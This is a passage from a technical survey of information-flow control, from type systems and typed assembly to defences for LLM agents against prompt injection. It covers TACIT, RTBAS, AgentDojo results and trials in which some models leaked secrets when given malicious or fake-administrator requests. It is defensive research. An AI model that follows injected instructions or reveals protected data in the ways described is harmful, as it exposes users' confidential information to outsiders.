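With fixed labels, a monitor accepts more than a type system does. For labels that can change, Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no sound, purely dynamic monitor can accept everything that Hunt and Sands's type system accepts. They call a monitor purely dynamic if its decisions don't depend on later code or on code in branches the run skips. Hunt and Sands's type system lets a variable's label differ from line to line. It accepts `secret := 0; if secret then public := 1` because `secret` no longer holds a secret when the program tests it. The fixed-label rules reject this program.

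Fenton's program, with a public output of `z` added at the end, is enough to show why:

1. In the run with `h` false, the program skips `y := false`. A purely dynamic monitor must therefore treat the run exactly as if that branch were empty. The program with an empty first branch is harmless and the type system accepts it, so the monitor must let the run print "false".
2. In the run with `h` true, the program skips `z := false`. The program with that branch empty always prints "true", and the type system accepts it as well. So the monitor must let this run print "true".

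A monitor that accepts both harmless programs therefore lets the original program print `h`, so a sound monitor has to stop at least one of them in some run.

A monitor can avoid this problem if it has some information about the code that did not run. When the program tests a secret, a hybrid monitor can scan both branches for assignments and raise the label of every variable that either branch might change. In Fenton's example, `y` and then `z` become secret in both runs. Russo and Sabelfeld showed that hybrid monitors can be sound and still accept more programs than Hunt and Sands' type system.

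Static checking has its own blind spots, mostly in programs that build data structures as they run:

```
draft := new record
draft.body := "hello"
copy := draft
copy.body := cancelled
```

After the last line, `draft.body` is also secret because `draft` and `copy` name the same record. Determining which names refer to the same record is undecidable in general, and Birgisson and colleagues note that static analyses reject programs of this kind. A monitor can handle them because it stores the label with the field's value.

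The two approaches also fail at different times. A type checker reports an error to the developer, who can fix the program before anyone depends on it. A monitor stops a program in use, perhaps halfway through a task, and whether it stops may depend on the secret. Russo and Sabelfeld's framework also covers monitors that suppress the offending output or replace it with a default value so the program can continue. With the mail assistant, the manager might then receive no summary, or a blank one, without anyone noticing until later.

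Type checking adds little or no run-time overhead because it finishes before the program starts, while monitoring adds work to nearly every operation. *CrowdFlow*, by Kerschbaumer, Hennigan and colleagues, reported that the overhead of tracking flows in JavaScript was preventing adoption, and proposed dividing the tracking among all the visitors to a web page so that each would bear only part of it.

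### Jif, LIO and the cost of adoption

Jif is a compiler for a version of Java in which a variable's type combines an ordinary type, such as integer, with a label that restricts how the program may use the variable's value. The compiler rejects programs containing flows that the labels forbid. Jif grew out of Myers's language JFlow and covers objects and exceptions, which the 1996 system did not.

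The most visible burden is writing labels. Inference reduces this work. Volpano and colleagues describe how a compiler can treat unknown labels as variables, collect the inequalities that the rules impose, and solve them. But inference can't supply the policy, so someone must still decide who may read each source and what each sink reveals. A library written without labels also needs them on its interface before checked code can safely call it.

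Exceptions are a less obvious expense. When a program throws an exception, it abandons the current code and jumps to a handler, which reveals that something happened:

```
try { if cancelled then throw; note := false }
catch { note := true }
```

This copies `cancelled` into `note`. The standard static approach checks everything after a possible secret exception under a secret pc. In a language where most operations can throw an exception, as Birgisson and colleagues observe of JavaScript, this approach treats a large share of the program as under secret control. Myers introduced a finer analysis that tracks the different ways a piece of code can end, which recovers some precision but gives the programmer more to understand.

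Policies that are unknown at compile time are also difficult to enforce. For example, the permitted readers of an email depend on its address line, which does not exist when the developer compiles the assistant. In *Dynamic Security Labels and Static Information Flow Control*, Zheng and Myers designed a language in which labels can vary at run time while a type system still controls the flows. A mail assistant nearly requires this support because each message has its own set of permitted readers.

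LIO, a Haskell library, checks information flow at run time. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2014) describes it as a floating-label system. A computation has one current label, which rises to cover whatever the computation reads, and the library refuses any write to a place whose label is below the current one. Costa and colleagues' basic agent similarly gives the model's context one label, which rises as messages arrive.

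With a single label, programmers don't have to annotate every local variable, but they must move work on secrets into separate computations that return labelled results, because a computation that has read a secret can no longer write anything public. In the mail assistant, the code that reads a confidential thread would have to be separate from the code that looks up a public web page. Letting the labels of stored data change over time would reduce the remaining annotations and make the library less restrictive. But Buiras and colleagues warned that naively adding changeable labels to a purely dynamic system can open a high-bandwidth covert channel, and they designed an extension to LIO that handles them safely.

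Most of the work for Jif's users is therefore adding labels and rewriting code that the compiler cannot analyze, while for LIO's users it is dividing up their programs. Both kinds of work are easiest in new software. Birgisson and colleagues note that adding annotations by hand is sometimes impossible for legacy code, and most of the code that an assistant calls is legacy code. In 2003 Sabelfeld and Myers, who had helped to develop security type systems, wrote that research on protecting confidential information had had relatively little impact on commercial systems.

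## Typed low-level languages and code written by a model

Jif's type checker examines source code, but the processor runs compiled code. A proof about the source therefore applies to the running program only if compilation preserves the proven property. Ordinary compilers are designed to preserve a program's results, but secrecy can also depend on other aspects of its behavior.

Compilation also removes structure that the typing rules rely on. The compiler replaces nested `if` blocks with jumps between addresses, so nothing marks where a branch ends and the checker may lower the program-counter label (pc). It also reuses registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. A register that held `cancelled` may hold a public counter a few instructions later, so no single label fits it. Compilation can change timing too. *CT-Wasm* (Watt, Renner and colleagues, 2018) notes that on some processors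 a division in C becomes a sequence of instructions whose running time depends on the numbers being divided. JavaScript's timing is even harder to predict, because the browser compiles the code while it runs and interrupts it to reclaim memory.

Compilers also have bugs, but a developer who checks the compiler's output doesn't have to trust the compiler, because a faulty translation either fails the check or still has the information-flow property. Yu and Islam (2006), in *A Typed Assembly Language for Confidentiality*, favour this approach because it leaves a small trusted computing base, meaning that few components have to work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The same check also works on untrusted programs that arrive as machine code without their source.

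### A type for every register

*From System F to Typed Assembly Language* (Morrisett, Walker and colleagues, 1998) presented typed assembly language, which keeps type information in the compiled program. Assembly is a readable form of machine code, in which a program is a collection of named blocks of instructions. The type system gives each block a precondition that specifies the type each register must have when the program enters the block.

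A later textbook chapter by Morrisett, also called *Typed Assembly Language*, uses a routine that multiplies `r1` by `r2` through repeated addition:

```
prod:  r3 := 0
       jump loop
loop:  if r1 jump done       (jumps when r1 is 0)
       r3 := r2 + r3
       r1 := r1 + -1
       jump loop
done:  jump r4
```

All three blocks have the same precondition. Registers `r1`, `r2` and `r3` hold integers, and `r4` holds the address of the block to return to. The checker goes through `loop` line by line and updates its list of register types as it goes:

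1. `if r1 jump done` requires an integer in `r1`, and the current types must satisfy the precondition of `done`. They do.
2. `r3 := r2 + r3` requires two integers and leaves an integer in `r3`.
3. `r1 := r1 + -1` likewise leaves an integer in `r1`.
4. `jump loop` requires the current types to satisfy the precondition of `loop`, which they still do.

The checker visits each line only once, however many times the loop runs, because it can assume every block's precondition while checking the others. If the last line of the program were `jump r1`, the check would fail because `r1` holds an integer, not an address.

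A register's type may change from one line to the next, so a block can reuse a register for values of different types. If two paths reach the same block, one with an integer in `r1` and the other with an address, the block's precondition can leave the type of `r1` open. Code in that block may copy `r1`, but it can't do arithmetic on it or jump to it. Leaving a type open can also force a procedure to preserve a register. If the procedure's type leaves the type of `r5` open and requires the same type on return, the procedure must return with the original value in `r5`, because it can't make another value of an unknown type.

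Morrisett proves that a well-typed machine state can always take another step and that the next state is also well typed. The machine therefore never jumps to an arbitrary number. This property, called control-flow safety, is necessary for any run-time check to be useful. Without it, a malicious program could skip the test for whether it may read a file and jump directly to the code that reads it.

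Memory is harder because two registers can hold the same address. Suppose `r1` and `r2` both point to places that hold code addresses. The program stores 0 through `r1`, loads a value through `r2` and jumps to it. The jump is harmless if the two places are different, but it goes to address 0 if they are the same. Morrisett avoids the problem with two kinds of pointer. A program can copy a shared pointer, but the type of what it points to never changes. A unique pointer allows the type to change, but the program can't copy it. Together they extend the guarantee to memory safety, which means that a program reads and writes only data it has been given access to. In *TALx86*, Morrisett, Crary and colleagues built a version for a large part of Intel's 32-bit instruction set.

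Type safety alone does not protect secrets. A password and a public counter can both be integers, so a well-typed program may copy the password into the counter.

### Code that arrives with a proof

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a more general scheme for operating-system kernels, in which the recipient of a program chooses the property. Necula set out the theory the following year in *Proof-Carrying Code*. A code producer sends a program to a code consumer that has no reason to trust it:

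1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It states which operations are allowed under which conditions, what holds when the program starts and what must hold when it returns.
2. The producer compiles the program and attaches an invariant to each loop, a statement that is true on every pass.
3. A short procedure turns the program and its invariants into a logical formula, the verification condition. For every read from memory, for example, the formula includes the requirement that the policy permits that address. If the formula is valid, the program obeys the policy.
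4. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
5. The consumer computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. It can then run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

Because the consumer recomputes the formula from the code it receives, tampering with the package can't make it accept code that violates the policy. A change to the code usually produces a formula that the proof doesn't prove. If the proof is still valid, the changed code still obeys the policy. A digital signature is weaker evidence because it identifies the author, and even trusted authors make mistakes.

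Proof-carrying code relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Necula estimated that a naive implementation of the checker's rules would take only a couple of pages of code. One experiment used packet filters, which select the network traffic an application receives and run inside the kernel for speed. Hand-written assembly filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a widely used interpreted language whose interpreter checks memory accesses at run time. But these filters had no loops, so they needed no loop invariants. Necula considered finding invariants the main difficulty for larger programs, and expected better results from compilers that generate proofs as they translate. Typed assembly language takes this approach. The programmer writes code that passes the type checker of a high-level language, and the compiler carries the proof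 of type safety down to the machine code.

Necula's verification condition describes one run at a time, which suits memory safety, but noninterference compares two runs. The consumer would therefore have to require a proof about the program combined with a copy of itself whose variables are renamed, or use a type system that tracks labels.

### Finding the end of a secret branch

In *A Typed Assembly Language for Non-interference* (2005), Medel, Compagnoni and Bonelli added labels to the register types and a pc to each block's precondition. The hard part was deciding when pc may come down again. Consider the program from the discussion of typing rules that sets the secret `plan` according to the secret `cancelled` and then raises the public `count`. With the three variables in `r1`, `r2` and `r3`, a compiler might produce this:

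```
start: bnz r1, yes           (jumps to yes when r1 is not 0)
       r2 := 2
       jmp next
yes:   r2 := 1
next:  r3 := r3 + 1
       halt
```

The source increments `count` after the conditional ends, so the count goes up whichever branch runs, but nothing in the assembly code marks `next` as the block where the branches rejoin. A checker that can't identify that point has to keep pc at H for the rest of the program, so it rejects the harmless update of `count`.

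Medel and colleagues restore the missing information with a stack of block names. The instruction `cpush next` records that the paths will meet at `next`. The instruction `cjmp next` requires `next` to be on top of the stack, removes it and jumps to that block.

```
start: cpush next            pc = L
       bnz r1, yes           r1 is H, so pc rises to H on both paths
       r2 := 2               pc = H    H ⊑ H   holds
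       cjmp next
yes:   r2 := 1               pc = H    H ⊑ H   holds
       cjmp next
next:  r3 := r3 + 1          pc = L    L ⊑ L   holds
       halt
```

An ordinary jump may lead only to a block whose pc is at least as high as the current one. Only `cjmp` can lower pc, but `cpush` requires the block it records to have a pc at least as high as the current one, so code inside a secret branch cannot name a new public block as its exit. The type system also forbids `halt` while the stack still holds a name, so neither path can end the program early. Any run that finishes must pass through `next`, and the code before it has changed only secret registers.

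Only the checker uses the stack. The assembler deletes `cpush` and turns `cjmp` into a plain jump, so the tracking adds no runtime overhead. Medel and colleagues proved termination-insensitive noninterference for the resulting machine code and left timing and power consumption out of scope. Yu and Islam's language uses compiler-generated annotations for the same purpose, and a follow-up, *More Typed Assembly Languages for Confidentiality*, added timing annotations with different rules for different settings.

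Researchers still use typed assembly to recover what compilation loses. Modern processors run some instructions early, based on a guess, and the work they discard after a wrong guess can leave traces of secrets. *Securing Cryptographic Software via Typed Assembly Language* (Song et al., 2025) presents a method that infers types for compiled cryptographic programs and uses them to rewrite the code so that secret and public data, which compilers normally mix on the stack, occupy separate parts of it. The protected programs ran 1.2% slower on average.

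### WebAssembly

WebAssembly, a low-level language that all major browsers run, avoids the lost-branch problem. It has `if` blocks and loops instead of arbitrary jumps, so the end of each branch remains visible. Because a module may come from anyone, browsers already type-check each one before running it, and they can do so in one pass.

CT-Wasm extends these checks to leaks of secrets, including leaks through timing, by adding types for secret numbers and secret memory. Its goal is constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secret values. A type checker can't measure time, so Watt and colleagues use a leakage model in which the attacker sees every branch condition, every memory address the program uses and the operands of every operation whose duration varies. The type system keeps secrets out of all of these.

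This is stricter than the usual typing rules. A program may not branch on `cancelled` at all, even if both branches write only to secret variables. With `cancelled` stored as 1 or 0, the programmer can instead write

plan := 2 − cancelled,

which gives 1 or 2 as before and executes the same instruction in both cases. Cryptographers already write in this style by hand, so Watt and colleagues argue that the restrictions cost them nothing extra. For a mail assistant, which would have to search and sort confidential text without ever branching on it, the cost would be much higher.

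CT-Wasm has a `declassify` instruction for results that are safe to publish, such as a ciphertext. Only functions marked as trusted may use it, and any function that calls a trusted function must also be marked as trusted. A developer who imports a library as untrusted therefore knows that the library can't declassify anything, even indirectly. Watt and colleagues gave machine-checked proofs of these properties and ported the TweetNaCl cryptographic library. The compiled code ran in constant time in their measurements, but they acknowledge that some gap always remains between a leakage model and real compilers and processors.

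*SecWasm* (Bastys, Algehed and colleagues, 2022) targets general-purpose programs. Its authors criticised earlier tools for WebAssembly because some ignored implicit flows or flows through memory, some lacked proofs, and CT-Wasm served only cryptography. SecWasm combines static and run-time checks to enforce termination-insensitive noninterference. It supports a wider range of programs than CT-Wasm but lacks its protection against timing attacks. Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues (2025) describe *Wanilla* as the first automatic, sound and fully static noninterference analysis for WebAssembly. They used it to verify memory integrity as well as secrecy. They point out that much WebAssembly is compiled from languages such as C that allow memory errors, and that such a program can still corrupt its own data despite the browser's protections.

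### Labels in the processor

SAFE, a computer system whose design Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues modelled, moves the monitor into hardware and needs no types from the compiler. The program counter and every word in the registers and memory each carry a 59-bit tag. For each instruction, the processor looks up a rule that maps the kind of instruction and the tags of the program counter and operands to new tags for the result and the program counter. For example, adding a public 7 to a secret 5 gives a secret 12.

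A table of all such rules would be enormous, so the hardware stores only those it has used recently. When it finds no rule for an instruction, it calls a trusted program, the fault handler, which either supplies the rule or reports a violation. Because the hardware does not interpret the tags, administrators can change the policy in software, and the same processor can enforce other properties, such as memory safety. Unlike typed assembly, which covers only programs that pass a type checker, SAFE tracks flows in arbitrary machine code.

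Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues checked their proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They first proved noninterference for an abstract machine with built-in labels. They then showed that a more realistic machine, with a rule cache and a fault handler written in machine code, behaves in the same way, so noninterference holds for it too. The proof therefore covers the instructions that enforce the policy as well as the policy itself.

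The verified model is much simpler than SAFE, however. It has a stack instead of registers and a rule cache with a single entry, and it halts the whole machine at any violation. It omits integrity labels, declassification and, most seriously, concurrency: it runs a single deterministic thread, while real operating systems run many. The team had hoped to verify all of SAFE's critical runtime services, but this proved too ambitious.

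### What types can show about a model's own code

The program that runs a trained model is ordinary code, even though the model is not. The program loads the model's fitted numbers and the context from memory, does a long series of multiplications and additions, and selects the next piece of text. A developer could write this program in a typed language and compile it to typed assembly.

The soundness theorem would then hold for any numbers in the registers and memory. No set of learned weights, and no text in the context, could make the program overwrite memory it doesn't own or jump to an address the attacker chose. A company that downloads a model from a stranger could use this guarantee without understanding what the weights do.

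But the attacker's message to the mail assistant doesn't corrupt memory. The program processes the message with the same arithmetic as the user's request and correctly computes a continuation containing a request to send private mail to an outsider. The output's type is text whether the request is harmful or harmless, so the type checker accepts both. Adding labels to the types wouldn't help much either, because the checker would again just assign the output the join of all the labels in the context.

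### The model as an untrusted producer

The situation is better when the model writes a program that the application checks before running. Many agents already work this way, generating one program instead of making a series of separate tool calls. In Necula's terms, the model is the code producer and the application is the consumer. The check is the same whether the model wrote the program to serve the user or to follow an injected instruction.

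Checking before the run also makes retries safe if no secret has entered the model's context, because neither the program's text nor the checker's result can then depend on one. The application can send the error message back to the model and let it try again. Retries under a run-time monitor are riskier, as the leak through CaMeL's retry loop showed.

Another approach applies the type rules while the model is writing. A language model produces text in tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines the model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each potential next token. Software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. Constrained generation removes tokens that can't lead to a valid program and draws from the rest.

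Deciding which tokens to remove is harder for types than for punctuation. A partial TypeScript program ending in `let n: number = "hello"` can still become well-typed, because adding `.length` turns the string expression into a number. The software therefore has to determine whether any well-typed completion exists. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) does this with automata that follow partial programs, first for a small typed language and then for TypeScript. The constraint more than halved compilation errors for a range of models when writing, translating and repairing code, and consistently increased the number of programs that worked.

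TypeScript's types have no security labels, so these results cover only whether the code works, not whether it keeps data secret. Checking the finished program is enough for a security guarantee, so constrained generation isn't necessary. It could still reduce the number of rejected programs if the type system were stricter.

### Agents that write Scala

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which applies a security type system to an agent's tool calls. TACIT accepts calls that contain Scala programs, compiles them and runs only those that pass the type checker. It relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3.

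A capability here is a program value that permits some effect, such as an open file or a network connection. Code that holds no capability for an effect cannot cause it. With capture checking, a function's type shows which capabilities it can use. A function of type `String -> String` uses none and is called pure, while one of type `String ->{f} String` may use `f`.

TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Agent code can't open the wrapper, but it can pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again. For the mail assistant, this would look as follows:

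```
val thread: Classified[String] = readThread("Project X")
thread.map(t => t.take(200))                accepted
thread.map(t => { outbox.send(t); t })      rejected
```

The function in the last line uses `outbox`, so its type is `String ->{outbox} String`, but `map` requires `String -> String`. The compiler therefore rejects the program before any mail is read.

The wrapper handles implicit flows without a pc label. Agent code can branch on the wrapped contents only inside a pure function, which can't write to anything public and whose result comes back wrapped. The confinement lemma for security types, that a branch on a secret leaves public variables unchanged, holds here because of the type of `map`.

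A program could defeat this by hiding a capability from the type checker. TACIT therefore compiles agent code in a restricted mode that forbids unchecked type casts, run-time inspection of types and calls to library code not declared safe. It also prevents a program from keeping a capability for later. For example, if code receives access to a directory for one block, the compiler won't let the block return a function that still uses that access. Exceptions can reveal secrets, but forbidding them would be impractical, so TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values that a program can wrap.

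The agent's own model, which may run on another company's servers, never receives classified text. If it prints a wrapped value, it gets only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the contents on a separate channel. A second, trusted model running locally can read wrapped text, and its answer is also wrapped. The agent can therefore have a confidential thread summarised without reading the thread or the summary. The types show that the summarising call has no access to tools, but they can't show that the service behind it deletes the text afterwards, so its operators have to ensure that it does.

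Odersky and colleagues treat the agent's model as a possible attacker, but they trust the Scala compiler, the runtime and their own library. Their guarantee therefore still depends on source code being translated correctly into running code, an assumption that typed assembly removes.

#### Leaks and completed tasks

They tested the system on a software project with a directory of secrets, including access keys and classified documents. In 120 trials, an injected instruction accompanied an ordinary task (12 tasks with 10 attacks each). In another 11, the user's own request was malicious. Some asked for the secrets outright, and others claimed to come from an administrator in an emergency. Each trial ran once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

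| Model and trials | Wrapped | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injected instructions (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injected instructions (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests (11) | 100% | 27.3% |

Sonnet resisted all 120 injections even without the types, so those trials show little about what the types add for that model. The malicious requests are more informative, because with plain text MiniMax revealed secrets in eight of eleven cases and Sonnet in two. The argument for the type system does not depend on these counts. The trials could have exposed a flaw in the implementation, but they did not.

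Both agents also completed more tasks with wrapped secrets than with plain text. Sonnet's completion rate was 99.2%, compared with 83.3% for plain text, and MiniMax's was 90.0%, compared with 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues caution that Sonnet's gain may be an artefact, because it often exceeded its time limit or stopped to warn the user about an injection. They also adapted AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection in settings such as banking and travel, and TACIT blocked all but one of the injections.

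Models did little worse, and sometimes better, when they wrote Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, three models each improved in both domains, by between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to structured results and helpful compiler errors. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five issues. In the customer-service tests, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed another attempt, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two. The recurring errors that Odersky and colleagues describe, such as mishandled null values and missing escape characters, are unrelated to secrecy, so the retry figures mostly measure the difficulty of writing Scala.

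Judging by these numbers, adoption may be easier for agents than it was for Jif's users, who had to annotate and restructure programs themselves. A model can rewrite a rejected program in seconds, but people still have to write the trusted parts, which came to about 1,000 lines of reusable Scala and a few hundred lines of tool descriptions for each customer-service domain.

#### What still gets through

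TACIT doesn't cover timing or termination, so an agent could leak a bit by making a function inside `map` run longer for some contents than others. The type system also doesn't track any outside program the agent starts, so the administrator has to restrict which commands it may run.

Untrusted text that isn't classified, such as a web page, still enters the agent's context and can influence the programs it writes. Odersky and colleagues argue that an injection can do real harm only by sending private data to the wrong place or by triggering a capability the agent was not given. This seems too narrow, because an agent with permission to change files in a directory can delete the wrong file. The type checker would also let the mail assistant send the manager a misleading summary, because the assistant's capability permits it to send the manager any message.

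## Which label a model's output should carry

Agent designers usually give a model's answer the join of all the labels in its context, because they can't tell which parts of the context affected the answer. This is safe but very restrictive, and several research groups have looked for ways to justify a smaller label.

### The case for the join

The argument rests on two premises:

1. Any part of the context may affect any part of the output.
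2. The label of a value must cover the label of every input that affected it. Otherwise people could learn about an input that they may not read, or untrusted data could pass as trusted.

The label of the output must therefore cover every label in the context, and the join is the least restrictive label that does.

The join is safe however badly the model behaves, because anyone who may read a text with this label may also read every item in the context. (Information absorbed in training needs separate treatment, for example separate modules for separate training data.)

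A rule that looks only at the labels in the context is safe for every model only if the label it gives the output covers every document's label. If the output's label doesn't cover the label of document 7, for example, a model that repeats document 7 word for word will reveal it to people who aren't allowed to read it.

Inspecting a model's output doesn't help you choose its label, because you can't tell from a single run whether the answer depended on a secret. You would also have to know what the model would have produced from a different context.

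The join rule is still current practice. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before running it. For a step s that uses the variables x₁, …, xₙ, the checker computes

label(s) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ),

where pc is the program-counter label. The system admits the step only if this label satisfies the policy of the tool, and the step's output inherits the label. Costa and colleagues call the corresponding rule for model responses sound but possibly too conservative.

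### Twenty documents

Suppose user B asks the assistant to write a report from twenty documents and send it to the manager, C. The documents have different sets of permitted readers, and the join of two sets is their intersection:

| Documents | Who may read each one | Who may read a text based on everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| 11–14 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
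| 15–17 | B, C, D, F | B, C, D |
| 18–19 | B, C, H | B, C |
| 20 | B, G | B |

The manager may read nineteen of the documents. Document 20 is a note between B and G about lunch, and it removes C from the permitted readers, so the assistant can't send the report even if the report never mentions lunch. This problem is called label creep, and it also affects later requests. If B next asks the assistant to send C the time of a meeting, the system blocks that message too, because the lunch note is still in the context.

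The problem grows quickly with the number of documents. If C has a 95% chance of being allowed to read each document, independently of the others, the chance that C is allowed to read all of them is 36% for twenty documents and 0.6% for a hundred. Real permissions tend to be correlated, so the true chance is probably higher. Integrity labels are even more restrictive, since a single untrusted document makes the whole output untrusted.

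*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an estimate of how many of these labels are unnecessary. It studied programs that fill the blanks of a prompt template with data and send the result to a model. In calls taken from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12–14% of the filled-in values left no visible mark on the output. Three language models made these judgements, and the researchers had to reconstruct the values from the surrounding code. If the figures are about right, the join was justified for roughly seven inputs in eight. But one unnecessary label is enough to block an action, as in the lunch note example.

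Designers can avoid some label creep by hiding data from the planner. The other way is to question the assumption that any input may affect any output.

### Dependences that a network's structure excludes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer handles each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. At position t, an attention head computes

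oₜ = aₜ₁v₁ + aₜ₂v₂ + … + aₜₜvₜ,

where vᵢ is a vector computed from position i, and the weights aₜᵢ are positive and add up to one. The sum stops at position t. This restriction, the causal mask, gives every later position a weight of exactly zero.

Later text therefore can't affect earlier positions. Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends only on the token there. If the vectors at positions 1 to t depend only on tokens 1 to t after some layer, the same is true after the next layer, because it computes each vector only from vectors at the same or earlier positions. This proves noninterference for a learned component, whatever its learned weights and input text, including text an attacker chooses.

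The causal mask prevents a document from affecting output that came before it, so anything the model produced before a sensitive document arrived can be given a low label. Costa and colleagues' basic agent already labels output this way, because its context label rises only when a new message comes in. But the model writes the report to C after all twenty documents have arrived, so the mask doesn't rule out influence from any of them.

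A developer could add a mask that stops the report's positions from attending to document 20, but the mask would also have to block indirect routes. If B's request comes after document 20 and the request's positions attend to the document, the report could pick up the document's information from the request. Limiting attention to nearby positions also leaves indirect routes open. If each position attends only to itself and the 999 before it, information can travel 999 positions in one layer and 29,970 in thirty.

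A masked document still takes up space in the input, so its length could affect the answer unless the software adjusts the position numbers. Some models also have layers that carry information forward without attention. In Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which Xu and colleagues tested, 21 of the 42 layers maintain a running state and only 4 use attention, so masking attention alone would not isolate a document. A mask that does isolate document 20 completely has much the same effect as deleting it, so the report can't draw on it even when it should.

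### Independence proofs for small networks

Even when a network's structure connects an input to the output, the input may have no effect. Consider a toy credit score that depends on income x and a protected attribute a, which is 0 or 1:

score = max(0, x + a) − max(0, a).

The attribute appears twice, but for any income of zero or more the score is x + a − a = x, so the attribute doesn't affect it. For an income of −1 (a loss), the score is 0 if a = 0 and −1 if a = 1. Anyone proving independence must therefore state which inputs the proof covers.

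Many networks consist of units like these, which either pass on a number or output zero. Once you fix which units pass their number on, the network is linear and the check is simple algebra. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of passing and zero units. The maximum is four for the toy score and over a billion for 30 units, so practical methods have to treat many combinations together.

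*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) automates this kind of reasoning for small classifiers. The analysis divides the possible inputs into regions and, for each region, either proves that the protected attribute can't change the classification or reports that it might.

Researchers have since certified transformers with related techniques, but Xu and colleagues classify that work as robustness certification, which concerns inputs close to a given one. No one seems to have proved independence for a model like Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model with 1,152 attention heads.

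Even if a report-writing model were small enough to verify, the claim that its output is independent of a document would be false for most documents, because the model is supposed to use them. Proofs of independence are better suited to a component with one narrow job and an input it should ignore. A fair classifier, for example, should ignore the protected attribute, and a classifier that sorts mail by sender should ignore the body.

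### Generating the answer again from less text

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method called permissive label propagation, which doesn't need a proof about the model. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method finds the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those messages alone. For the report, this would work as follows:

1. The model writes a report from all twenty documents.
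2. The software searches for a smaller set of documents from which the model writes a similar report.
3. The software returns the report written from the smaller set and labels it with the join of that set's labels.

If documents 1 to 19 are enough, the report gets the label {B, C} and can go to the manager. According to Costa and colleagues, the second response is about as useful as the first and can have a more permissive label.

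The search takes a lot of computation. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a naive version tries every subset of the documents, which means about a million subsets for twenty documents. An optimised version tries combinations of security levels instead, but still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels. The paper also notes that the method labels only the response and doesn't specify what happens when an agent then calls tools.

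The returned report can't copy anything from document 20, because the model wrote the report without that document. But the choice of documents can still leak information. Suppose a secret memo records which of two public proposals the company has accepted, and an outsider asks the assistant which one is better. With the memo and both proposals in its context, the model recommends the accepted proposal. Given only one proposal, it recommends that one. The search keeps whichever proposal reproduces the original answer, so the answer is labeled public even though it reveals which proposal the company accepted.

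This is an implicit flow, since the memo determines which computation produces the public result. The typing rules would add the memo's label through pc, so the result's label would again be the join of all the labels. The leak disappears if the software chooses the documents without looking at their contents. In the twenty-document example, ordinary code could drop document 20 before calling the model because C is not on that document's list of readers. The software must know the recipient in advance, and the reader lists must not be secret.

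#### RTBAS

RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, replaces the search with a single screening step before each response or tool call:

1. A screener estimates which regions of the conversation the next step needs.
2. The software masks the other regions, so the model never receives them.
3. The next step gets the labels of the remaining regions.
4. If those labels satisfy the policy, the tool call runs automatically. Otherwise the system asks the user to confirm it.

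One version of the screener is a second language model prompted to reason about dependencies. The other is a small neural network trained on attention scores. An input token's score estimates how much less probability the model would assign to its output if that token were missing. To compute it, the software multiplies each attention weight by the sensitivity of the model's error to that weight, then sums the absolute values of the products over all heads and layers.

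The scores don't have to come from the agent's own model. Zhong and colleagues used OPT-125m, a very small open model, to process recorded tool calls by agents based on GPT-4o and Claude. They labelled 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls as dependent or independent. Between 74% and 86% of the scores for independent pairs were below 0.2. For dependent pairs, 14% of the scores with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude were also below 0.2, so a cut-off there would have missed many dependencies.

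On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy, and the number of tasks the agents completed fell by less than 2%. In a second test, on accidental leaks of private data, RTBAS matched a perfect screener in all but one task, running the same tool calls without confirmation.

RTBAS removes the regions it judges irrelevant, so a screening mistake is less dangerous than if the software only changed the label. A wrongly masked message may spoil the answer, but the model can't copy from it. The choice of regions can still leak information, as in the memo example. Screening also gives an attacker a second target, because the screener has to process the attacker's message to decide whether to mask it. Success against a benchmark's attacks is only weak evidence that the screener would withstand messages written to mislead it.

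### GIF: measuring flow in bits

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that noninterference is the wrong target for language models. Ordinary software can often meet it, but in a language model any token may slightly affect any later token, so an analysis that requires zero flow either blocks nearly everything or takes too long to compute. The paper proposes measuring the flow instead, using a measure called Geometric Information Flow (GIF), and intervening only when the flow is large.

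A model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. GIF concerns one span of the text, such as the attacker's sentence, and one output token. Imagine adding random noise U to the span's embeddings, with variance τ in every direction, and then drawing the next token Y. The flow is the mutual information between the two:

I(U; Y) = H(average of the next-token probabilities) − average of H(next-token probabilities),

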